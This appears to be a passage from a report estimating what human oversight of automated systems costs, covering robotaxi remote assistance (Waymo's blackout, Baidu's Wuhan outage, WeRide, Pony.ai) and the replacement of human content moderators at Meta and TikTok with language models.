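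The company has not published the number of requests, but by a rough calculation they could easily have overwhelmed the staff. If each request took one minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour. If all 829 cars had been in the dark area together, one request from each car every 12 minutes would have occupied every assistant, leaving nobody for Waymo's other cities. A taxi in a city centre can meet several traffic lights in 12 minutes, so requests could have come that often.

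Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to this. This is also a second way the queueing formula fails, because a delay in answering one request can cause another.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, including some that the company says were caused by ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

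*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency wrote it with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Cars that take no new passengers still have to get off the road, which is hard on a congested street with its lights out.

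Three of the incidents held up the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it before other units could get in. This was well before the surge in requests that Waymo describes.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff phoned the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
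- At 5:32 p.m., firefighters went to a working fire near Grant Avenue. The city sent two messages telling driverless-car companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher who called for its removal was still on hold at 5:53.

Waymo runs a separate hotline for police, fire and ambulance services, and it failed along with the assistance queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, ended up texting the locations of blocking cars to Waymo's co-chief executive, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Mass Transit (2026). The power cut does not fully explain the hotline's failure, because dispatchers had also called it five times during an emergency in June 2025, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective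 response.

Experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have cleared the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without asking. Missy Cummings, whose missile and drone experiments are described above, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to govern how operators use remote assistance.

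The timeline supports Koopman's view, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo's remedies partly address all of these views except the last. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so they can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo thus chose to reduce λ in the formula. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say when they would increase capacity to ensure faster responses.

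Waymo cut human checks because its fleet had grown. It wrote that it had set up the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was now refining them "to match our current scale". The immediate reason was delay, not the assistants' wages. Whether the change makes the cars less safe depends on how often an assistant would have told a car to stay put, and neither the filing nor the blog post gives that number.

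### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu's Apollo Go service runs about 1,000 robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan. One Tuesday evening, police began to receive reports that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number affected at 100 or more. That is about a tenth of the fleet at once, close to the proportion in the worked example.

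When Apollo Go robotaxis malfunctioned in Wuhan, some stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions, no injuries, and waits of nearly two hours for some passengers. Emergency buttons in the cars failed and the customer service lines were busy, so some passengers called the police.

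Passengers' accounts vary a good deal. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that one man's emergency calls kept cutting off and that he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger who pressed the button after ten minutes and within seconds reached a person, who blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let him get out. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a third passenger, who was on an elevated ring road. He could open the doors but stayed in his seat because traffic was rushing past. His car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded.

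Some remote staff were therefore working and could help the passengers who got through. It is less clear whether they could have moved the cars. Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure, and by early September Baidu had not published the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with the company's central system than had a driving software fault. If he is right, the cars could not reliably send requests or receive advice, and more remote staff would have helped little.

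In San Francisco, there were too few people to handle the requests. In Wuhan, the probable fault also disabled the channel people would have used to help remotely, just when every car needed it. Traffic police and company staff had to go from car to car, lead the passengers out and have the vehicles towed. They finished evacuating people in the early hours of the morning. The example's ten minutes per car would be optimistic for a crew that has to drive through the resulting jam.

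An operator can prepare for this kind of failure by making the car able to reach the roadside without a connection, which leaves less work for people afterwards. Hiring more remote assistants helps only while the connection holds. Zhu said that the affected vehicles should ideally have pulled over. Baidu suspended the Wuhan service for four months, and Smy (2026) reported in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* that China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits until the summer.

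### Work that falls on public crews

In both cities, people who did not work for the operator did part of its oversight work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the March hearing that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. SFCTA reports that Waymo agreed it relied too much on responders. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, conceded that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

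Public crews carried out few of the documented removals. Waymo knows of two cars that responders moved during the blackout, and the city recorded at least four such incidents. The city believes it undercounted, because crews put emergency duties before paperwork. Even so, Waymo's own people probably retrieved most of the 63 cars.

Oversight takes more time than the number of cars suggests, and wages are a poor measure of that time's value. At $30 an hour, the two hours and 36 minutes that dispatchers spent on the hotline were worth $78. But 911 calls were about 40 percent above average that day, and the $78 doesn't account for the patient who waited an extra 40 minutes for an ambulance.

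Responders also step in on ordinary days. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases, although the company has its own roadside assistance team. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, an officer had to move a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance. Officials told Axios that this took little time and did not significantly affect patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). A taxi driver would wake a passenger who fell asleep, but in a driverless car a sleeping passenger can lead to a 911 call. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026) quotes testimony to Austin's city council that such calls are "very resource-heavy".

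The work police and fire departments do to clear stalled cars is part of the human cost of running them, but it does not appear in the operator's accounts, so an oversight share calculated from company figures is too low. It also gives the operator less reason to keep spare staff. In the thousand-car example, being ready for a mass stoppage would cost $7.4 million a year, and a company that can count on those departments avoids much of that expense. One possible solution discussed at the hearing was for Waymo to pay workers from companies such as DoorDash, the delivery service, to help stalled cars, which would shift some of the cost back to the operator.

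## Robotaxis and what remote assistance costs per mile

On an ordinary day, remote assistance costs Waymo roughly 9 cents a mile, about a twentieth of what a driver in every car would cost. This estimate combines the company's own figures with an assumed wage of $30 an hour. The cost is so low because the assistants answer short questions while the cars drive themselves.

### What a remote assistant does

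Aurora (2026) and the six other companies that Senator Markey questioned described the job in letters to him. Waymo's letter gives the most detail. A request goes through these steps:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of question.
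3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases, it finds the answer before the assistant replies.
4. If it does not, the assistant's advice reaches the car within seconds on average. The task may be as simple as checking that the cabin is clean, or as hard as suggesting a path around an obstacle.
5. The software compares the advice with current conditions, then uses or rejects it.
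6. The assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

The third step failed for some cars at San Francisco's dark traffic lights, which is why they stood waiting.

Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's cars stop safely before requesting help and send a proposed plan that the assistant can approve or replace. May Mobility's assistants approve driving choices that fall outside a car's pre-approved behaviour. A senior team at Waymo also deals with collisions, speaks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

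Some remote assistance reduces the need for later assistance. Motional trains its driving software on plans its assistants have reviewed. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6 percent, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. The drop shows that the software learned to handle one kind of problem, but it doesn't measure how far the total number of interactions fell.

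### Remote driving and safety monitors

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a car over a network connection. Each driver can handle only one car at a time, and connection delays matter much more than they do when staff only give advice. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive cars remotely on the road. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, cannot exceed 10 mph, and must first have tried everything else. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but wrote that nobody had used it outside training.

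Tesla's stated reason for remote driving is that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or first responders. A few minutes of one person's time could replace a crew's trip through traffic, which would have been useful in San Francisco. Tesla named remote centres in Austin and Palo Alto but gave no staff numbers from which to calculate a cost per mile.

A safety monitor rides in the car and can intervene at any moment. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that Motional's cars typically operate with someone supervising in person. With a monitor in every car, the operator pays one wage per car, as a taxi owner does.

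### Waymo's figures

Waymo reported on February 17, 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. They served 3,000 vehicles, which each week drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision ratio | 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 people | 43 vehicles per person |
| Staff hours per week | 70 people × 168 hours | 11,760 hours |
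| Human time per mile | 11,760 hours ÷ 4 million miles | 10.6 seconds |
| Human time per ride | 11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 rides | 1.8 minutes |
| Cost per mile at $30 an hour | $352,800 ÷ 4 million miles | 8.8 cents |
| Cost per ride at $30 an hour | $352,800 ÷ 400,000 rides | 88 cents |

The times are upper limits, because the cars drove more than four million miles and the staff hours include time spent waiting for requests. Waymo treated its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but its letter gives the fleet size and the number of people on duty.

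The ratio of 43 includes every car Waymo owns, even those parked or charging. If half the fleet is on the road at once, each person serves about 21 working cars. This does not affect the cost per mile, which is based on the distance the cars drove.

The wage has a larger effect on the estimate, which changes by 2.9 cents a mile for every $10 change in hourly pay. Breaks add to the cost if Waymo's figure of 70 excludes assistants on break. At May Mobility, assistants actively work for 6 hours and 55 minutes of a shift of 7 hours and 45 minutes, so keeping one seat filled takes 12 percent more staff time. The same allowance at Waymo would raise the estimate from 8.8 cents a mile to about 10.

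Staffing 70 posts around the clock would take about 320 employees, at 4.6 per post. At $30 an hour, this would cost $18.4 million a year, or $6,132 per car.

### Compared with a driver

A driver's cost per mile depends on how many miles the car covers in an hour. If Waymo's cars are out for 12 hours a day, they average 16 miles an hour, including stops and waits between rides. A driver at $30 an hour would then cost $1.89 a mile, or 21 times as much as remote assistance. Even at $20 an hour, a driver would cost 14 times as much per mile as remote assistance at $30 an hour.

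The driver's cost may change as robotaxis spread. Gridwise found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Their pay per hour did not necessarily fall, since they also worked less.

Oversight's share of Waymo's average cost per mile depends on the total, which the company's letter does not give. The share would be 9 percent if the total were $1 a mile and 3 percent if it were $3. Both shares are far below the 63 percent in the earlier example, where each of a machine's actions gets a minute of checking.

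### Empty miles and undisclosed requests

Passengers pay only for the miles they ride. Hubbard (2026) analysed state data for the third quarter of 2026 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 47.9 percent of them without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. At that share, 8.8 cents per mile driven works out to 17 cents per mile with a passenger.

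The data also include 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a car. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters, but stops per 100 rides rose from roughly 3.3 to 4 because empty driving increased while the number of rides fell slightly. Keeping a car moving for longer therefore doesn't guarantee a lower cost per ride, since the car may also need help on empty miles that bring in no fares.

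Hubbard's count probably refers to what the CPUC, the state's utilities commission, calls stoppage events, in which a car is not moving when it should be. Waymo said in its filing after the San Francisco blackout that an event must last at least 120 seconds, with the car unable to proceed without outside help, though the help may not have been necessary in every case.

Long stops seem to account for only a small part of the assistants' work. A car makes 4.9 of them per 1,000 miles, or about one every 204 miles. If the February staffing of 10.6 seconds of human time per mile still applied, Waymo would be paying for 36 minutes of human time per long stop. Most of that time must go to shorter requests, other tasks or waiting.

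The staffing figures do not show how often those shorter requests come. If assistants are busy 60 percent of the time, they could be answering a 30-second request every 5 miles or a two-minute request every 19 miles. The cost per mile is the same, but in the first case the cars need human help about four times as often.

The companies gave the senator different reasons for withholding this frequency. Waymo argued that disclosing it would show competitors how fast its engineering was advancing. May Mobility said that companies measure it differently and that the numbers could mislead. A regulator could address May Mobility's objection by setting one definition for all companies, as California did for long stops.

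Waymo wrote that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected the improvement to continue. The flat rate of long stops in California does not support that expectation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the data cover only two quarters and short requests could have become rarer while long stops did not.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The cost per mile also doesn't measure whether remote assistants answer correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described one assistant's mistake in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up children in Austin with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent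 remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

A remote assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and there were no crashes. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

Markey's office argued that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software ignores dangerous advice. The software can reject some kinds of advice more easily than others. If an assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the software can detect the cyclist through its sensors and refuse. In Austin, the software had requested the one fact it could not determine confidently, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Without the assistant, the car might have stayed where it was.

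The office also said the assistant might have lacked an American driving licence or seen outdated images because of a slow connection. According to the NTSB, the assistant who misread this familiar American sight was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is not evidence against offshore staff.

Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and handling time. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification for that task until retrained. There is no evidence that the Austin assistant was hurrying. Still, an operator that measures both has to decide how many extra seconds to allow for a more reliable answer, and a calculation like the one above includes only the seconds.

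### Assistants in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's assistants work in two cities in the Philippines. None of the other six companies employs remote assistants abroad. If a Philippine assistant costs $10 an hour and an American one $30, the average is $20, and remote assistance costs 5.9 cents a mile instead of 8.8. Waymo would save $6.1 million a year by filling 35 posts at the lower rate. The $10 figure is an assumption. Waymo says it uses several countries to provide continuous service and protect against an outage at one site.

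The time difference may also save money, because staff in the Philippines can cover California's late evening and night during their own afternoon and evening. That would reduce the need to pay the higher night wages that were historically one of the limits on shift work.

The Markey office objects that the overseas assistants hold local driving licences, not American ones, and that messages take longer to reach them. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from its American centres. The extra tenth of a second could matter to a remote driver, but it matters much less to someone whose advice takes seconds to prepare, provided that the car checks conditions again before acting. The objection about licences is more serious, because the job includes interpreting road scenes. Waymo replies that it trains overseas staff in the road rules where its cars operate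 and reserves the most complex emergencies for its American team.

Offshoring lowers the wage in the cost formula without changing how often cars need help or how long each request takes. A drop in Waymo's oversight costs could therefore come from better software, lower wages or both.

### WeRide and Pony.ai

WeRide, a Chinese operator, is the clearest case of a shrinking human share. In its results for 2025, WeRide (2026) reported going from 10 vehicles per person in 2024 to 40, "making labor cost marginal" (that is, small). Total cost of ownership, which covers buying and running a car, fell by about 38 percent over the period.

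If wages and hours stayed the same, four times as many vehicles per person would cut remote staff cost per vehicle by 75 percent. WeRide's average cost fell to 62 percent of its earlier level, so oversight's share of it would have fallen to about 40 percent of what it was (0.25 ÷ 0.62). The underlying figures come from a company presentation to investors and give only proportions.

Pony.ai supplies an amount in money. According to *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, its newest cars in that city covered their own costs in February 2026, earning an average of 338 yuan a day from 23 orders. The costs it counted were:

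- depreciation of the car and its self-driving equipment
- charging and maintenance
- remote operations
- insurance
- labour
- parking and network infrastructure

Remote operations appear separately from other labour, but the company gave no amount for either.

Suppose WeRide's cars now also cost 338 yuan a day, and a remote assistant costs 40 yuan an hour. With 40 vehicles per person, staffing one post around the clock costs 24 yuan per car per day, or 7 percent of the total. With 10 vehicles per person, it would have cost 96 yuan. WeRide's reported saving of 38 percent implies an earlier total of 545 yuan, of which oversight would have been 18 percent. About a third of the saving would have come from cheaper remote staffing.

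This is more than the word "marginal" suggests. WeRide's chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, later told analysts on a call in May that the efficiency of remote operations has a "very meaningful impact" on the cost of each vehicle (WeRide, 2026). She added that the company had not yet reached 40 vehicles per person outside China.

WeRide attributes the higher ratio to better remote assistance technology and to GENESIS, its simulator for training driving software on rare situations. Fleet growth alone probably doesn't explain a fourfold increase, since ten times as many cars only about doubled the ratio in the earlier queueing example. China also has a guideline on minimum staffing, so the ratio depends partly on regulators.

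Neither company's cost per vehicle includes the cost of developing software that needs less help. WeRide spent 363 million yuan on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, when it had at most about 1,300 robotaxis. That is about 3,100 yuan per robotaxi per day, compared with the 72 yuan saved on remote staff in the example. The research also serves WeRide's driver-assistance products and cars it has not yet built, so not all of it should be charged to today's fleet. But some of the fall in human cost comes from replacing recurring wages with a fixed development expense, which pays off only if the fleet becomes much larger.

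### Why use matters more than remote staff

Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) modelled the cost of robotaxi services using 27 interviews. They found that utilization and mileage affected cost most, and that economies of scale came early in a fleet's growth. Operators now have thousands of cars in service, and the operators' results offer a rough test of both findings.

Pony.ai's break-even figures support the finding on utilization. A car breaks even at 338 yuan a day from 23 orders, or 14.70 yuan an order. Between early 2025 and November of that year, the company's cars across China averaged 15 rides a day. At that rate and the same revenue per order, a car would earn 220 yuan a day, 118 yuan less than its daily cost. Charging and cleaning would cost somewhat less with fewer rides, so the real gap would be smaller, but it would probably still exceed the 72 yuan saved in the example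 by moving from 10 to 40 vehicles per person.

Robotaxi companies differ modestly in daily trips per vehicle but much more in cost. WeRide averaged more than 17 trips per vehicle per day in China in the first quarter of 2026, and Waymo's February figures imply 19. Waymo's remote assistance costs an estimated 88 cents per ride, which is about two-fifths of Pony.ai's entire cost per ride of 14.70 yuan, or $2.10 at seven yuan to the dollar. A supervision ratio that is affordable at American fares could therefore be far too expensive in Shenzhen, unless wages are lower there too.

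WeRide's experience fits less well with the idea that economies of scale come early. If fleet growth helped each supervisor oversee more vehicles, the company was still saving on staff per vehicle as its fleet passed a thousand. But in a model of the whole service, most of the savings can come early even while one cost continues to fall.

Cheaper hardware has lowered capital cost as well. Pony.ai cut the cost of parts for its newest system by 70 percent compared with the previous generation, and WeRide cut it by 15 percent for its latest car. Cheaper hardware alone would raise oversight's share of average cost, but WeRide's share fell because its human cost per car dropped much faster.

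### Cleaning, charging and field work

Waymo described remote assistants as a relatively small portion of the staff who support its fleet. Most of the others do work largely unrelated to checking the software.

| Work | What mainly makes it grow | Human oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering cars' requests | Miles driven | Yes |
| Managing collisions and speaking to police | Incidents | Yes |
| Supervising test drives | New software and new cities | Yes, but as part of development |
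| Fetching stuck cars | Problems that nobody can solve remotely | Partly |
| Cleaning | Rides | No |
| Charging and repairs | Miles driven | No |

The estimate of 9 cents a mile covers the first two rows, because Waymo's 70 people include its senior emergency team. It leaves out the workers who fetch cars. These workers also correct what the automated system has done, so counting only remote staff understates the oversight cost for an operator whose cars often get stuck.

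Cleaning is harder to automate than driving in some respects. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found human faeces in the back seat. The cost of a ride should include this labour, but counting it as oversight would make human checking look far more expensive than it is, and would wrongly suggest that an operator could save on cleaning by trusting its software more.

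Cleaning and charging are also part of the marginal cost of driving. Suppose a car uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a worker earning $30 an hour spends 20 minutes a day cleaning it. At Waymo's average of 190 miles a day, charging costs 8 cents a mile and cleaning 5 cents. Remote assistance, at 9 cents, is about two-fifths of the combined cost of all three. Including tyres, repairs and wear would reduce its share of marginal cost.

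### What growth does to the incentive

Robotaxis are therefore a counterexample to the claim that checking comes to dominate cost, but operators have a growing reason to save on it as their fleets expand. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reported in October 2026 that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and, citing the news site Semafor, that it planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of 43 vehicles per person, 20,000 cars would need 467 people on duty, at a cost of $123 million a year. Doubling the ratio would save $61 million a year, compared with $9 million for the February fleet.

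Waymo told the senator that it expects to adjust staffing as its cars need less help. If requests per mile and staff per car both fall by half, each request can still get the same attention. But if the company cuts staff faster than requests fall, cars wait longer or assistants hurry. Outsiders who see only the number of staff can't tell which is happening, so the companies' silence about request rates matters more as fleets grow.

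At some operators, the supply of remote assistants limits how much the vehicles can run, and the company loses revenue or pays for night staff instead of doing without the assistants. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more of them or reduce the number of available cars. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks at all hours, has its assistants work 12-hour day and night shifts. Most of May Mobility's assistants work between 9:45 a.m. and 6 p.m., which presumably restricts when its cars can run without anyone aboard.

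When an operator spends too little on preparing for failures, other operators bear some of the consequences. The permit freeze that followed Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan prevented WeRide from getting new cars approved in China, though its existing cars stayed on the road. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, told analysts that companies with good safety records should be rewarded and those with poor ones punished.

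## Content moderation and the replacement of human reviewers

Content moderators decide which posts, advertisements and accounts a platform removes, hides or leaves alone. A decision costs roughly 40 cents when a person makes it and about an eighth of a cent when a language model does, on assumptions explained below. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have both made deep cuts to their European moderation staff while software took over more of the decisions. Many moderators were making the decisions themselves rather than checking a machine's, so these cuts are not a clear example of operators saving money by reducing human oversight of AI.

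### How a post reaches a person

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, describes the usual route:

1. Software examines the post. It looks for copies of material that Meta has already banned, and uses AI to estimate how likely the post is to break a rule. Users can also report a post.
2. In clear cases the software removes the post or shows it to fewer people. It sends some of the others to a person.
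3. Software ranks the waiting posts by severity, by how fast they are spreading and by how likely they are to break a rule.
4. A reviewer decides, and labels the rule that the post breaks.
5. The author can appeal against a removal, and a user who reported a post can appeal against a decision to leave it up. Some then go to an outside dispute body or a court.

Reviewers' decisions and most appeals require human time. Ranking posts for review requires only computing, and it lets the platform choose how much reviewer time to pay for, because reviewers may never reach posts low in the queue. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Meta decided which posts got no human review partly by how serious a threat they posed and how many people were likely to see them. The company declined to say how many user reports got no human review.

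Automated decisions also depend on human work. Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and reviewers judge what it would have done. Staff later audit random samples of decisions made by software and by colleagues, and Meta uses reviewers' labels to train the next version. The cost of an automated decision therefore includes human time that the platform has already paid for.

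### Volumes and staff

The table sets Meta's report beside TikTok's figures for a year later, which come from Social Media Today, a trade news site.

| | Facebook, January–June 2025 | TikTok, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in the EU | 264 million | 189 million |
| Removals | 23.8 million | about 104 million |
| Share removed automatically | 81% | 94.1% |
| Other removals | 4.5 million | about 6.1 million |
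| Moderators | 7,932, shared with Instagram | 3,738 |

The automated shares depend heavily on what each company counts. Software carried out 99 percent of Facebook's 10.9 million spam removals. Without spam, the automated share falls to 66 percent. Software removed only 15 percent of the posts that broke the rules on bullying and 11 percent of those that broke the rules on violence and incitement, where the meaning often depends on who is speaking to whom.

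TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives 112 million for the second half, the first period in which the company counted comments, which are mostly short. Most of that fourfold rise probably comes from including comments.

The staff numbers are just as hard to compare. Two-thirds of Meta's 7,932 reviewers work in Spanish or Portuguese, and they review content in those languages from around the world. The total also excludes about 4,600 people worldwide who review material such as nudity, which doesn't require knowledge of a particular language.

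### What one decision costs

Meta's report does not give the reviewers' pay or daily quotas, so the inputs here are assumptions. The cost per decision is the cost of a shift divided by the number of decisions made in it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a reviewer per hour | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Cost of an eight-hour shift | $80 | $160 | $240 |
| Decisions per shift | 800 | 400 | 100 |
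| Time per decision | 36 seconds | 72 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| Cost per decision | 10 cents | 40 cents | $2.40 |

Judging by TikTok's figures, the middle estimate may be too low. Its 6.1 million non-automated removals come to about 1,640 per moderator in six months, or 13 per working day. If each moderator made 400 decisions a day, only 3 percent would end in a removal, which seems low when software has already picked out the suspicious posts. Moderators also handle appeals and other work, but some probably make far fewer than 400 decisions a day.

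Suppose the model reads 5,000 tokens, covering the post, its context and the relevant rules, and writes 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices of 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, reading costs 0.1 cents and writing 0.024 cents, or 0.124 cents in total. The reviewer in the middle column costs more than 300 times as much, and even the cheapest reviewer costs 80 times as much. A video that takes up 100,000 tokens would raise the model's cost to 2 cents. Meta runs its own model and pays for chips and electricity instead of tokens, so these prices are only a guide to its costs.

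Because the gap is so wide, people can account for nearly all of the marginal cost even after models take over most decisions. A thousand decisions by people cost $400. If models make 900 of them, the total falls to about $41, of which $40 is for people. The platform's spending on reviewers falls by nine-tenths, but the human share falls only from 100 percent to 97 percent, so a manager looking for further savings would still look at human review.

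Appeals bring back some of the cost of human review. Facebook received 2.25 million appeals against removals in the half-year, or about one for every eleven posts it removed. If a person reviews each appeal at a cost of 40 cents, appeals add an average of nearly 4 cents to the cost of each removal, about 30 times the cost of the model's original decision. A more accurate model would reduce this cost, but so would making the appeal button harder to find.

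### Meta's change in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. It promised to use each system only after seeing it consistently outperform existing methods. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those vendors and reports that the new tools use large language models. Older classifiers had often misread satire and new slang.

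The change went faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). According to the report, Meta planned for models to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, and had trained them partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Staff had reportedly been using Google's Gemini for the work, and Meta told them to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

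Covalen, a Dublin company that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, put about 400 jobs at risk in November 2025, and its staff went on strike in January over redundancy pay and union recognition. A second round of cuts in the spring threatened up to 720 more jobs, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation* (2026), though Covalen did not confirm that number. Both figures count jobs under consultation, some of which may have been kept. A week before the second round, Meta had announced that it would cut about 8,000 of its own jobs, a tenth of its workforce.

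Social Media Today reports that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 by the company's next European report, a drop of 23 percent.

An even larger cut came before the March announcement, when Telus, a Canadian company, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 as its contract with Meta ended. In September 2026 a Spanish union asked a court to cancel the redundancies. The union alleges that the companies were retaliating against workers for exercising their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the laid-off workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. If the court agrees with the union, at least one of the large cuts had a cause unrelated to the price or quality of AI.

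### TikTok's cuts

TikTok started cutting moderators earlier. It had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, according to Euronews (2024), and has 41 percent fewer now. Its audience grew over the same period. TikTok had one moderator for every 21,600 European users in late 2023 and one for every 50,600 by mid-2026.

The decline in the European total has stopped for now, since TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026. But cuts continue in Dublin. Meath Chronicle's *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026) reported the plan in July, when the company had about 2,000 staff in Ireland. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) added in August that 320 new posts would offset some of the losses and that about 300 workers would go overall. Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026)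 describes TikTok and Meta as turning to AI and moving part of the work elsewhere.

### Are the models more accurate?

Meta says its new systems make fewer mistakes than its review teams and find more violations. The best result in its March announcement was for adult sexual solicitation, where the systems caught twice as much violating content as review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The average that Meta gave the Financial Times was lower, at 13 percent fewer errors and 10 percent more violations found. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, a model with 13 percent fewer errors gets 8.7 wrong. That would be an improvement, but a small one compared with the difference in cost.

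Meta also estimates what share of its removals are correct, whether a person or software made them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the figure at just over 90 percent for Facebook and 87 percent for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means about one in eleven Facebook removals was still wrong. Accuracy therefore held steady on Facebook and improved on Instagram while models took over much of the work, which is evidence against the fear that replacing reviewers would make accuracy collapse.

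That measure excludes harmful posts that stay up. For those, Meta estimates the fraction of content views that involve each kind of violation. On Facebook, the rate for nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta credits to language models. The rate for violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributes to world events.

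In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would also help estimate how common violations are, starting with the next reports. If the model that measures violations misreads the same slang as the model that removes them, both will miss the same posts and the reports will understate how common violations are. Human measurement has problems too. Meta suspects that better training for reviewers explains an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025.

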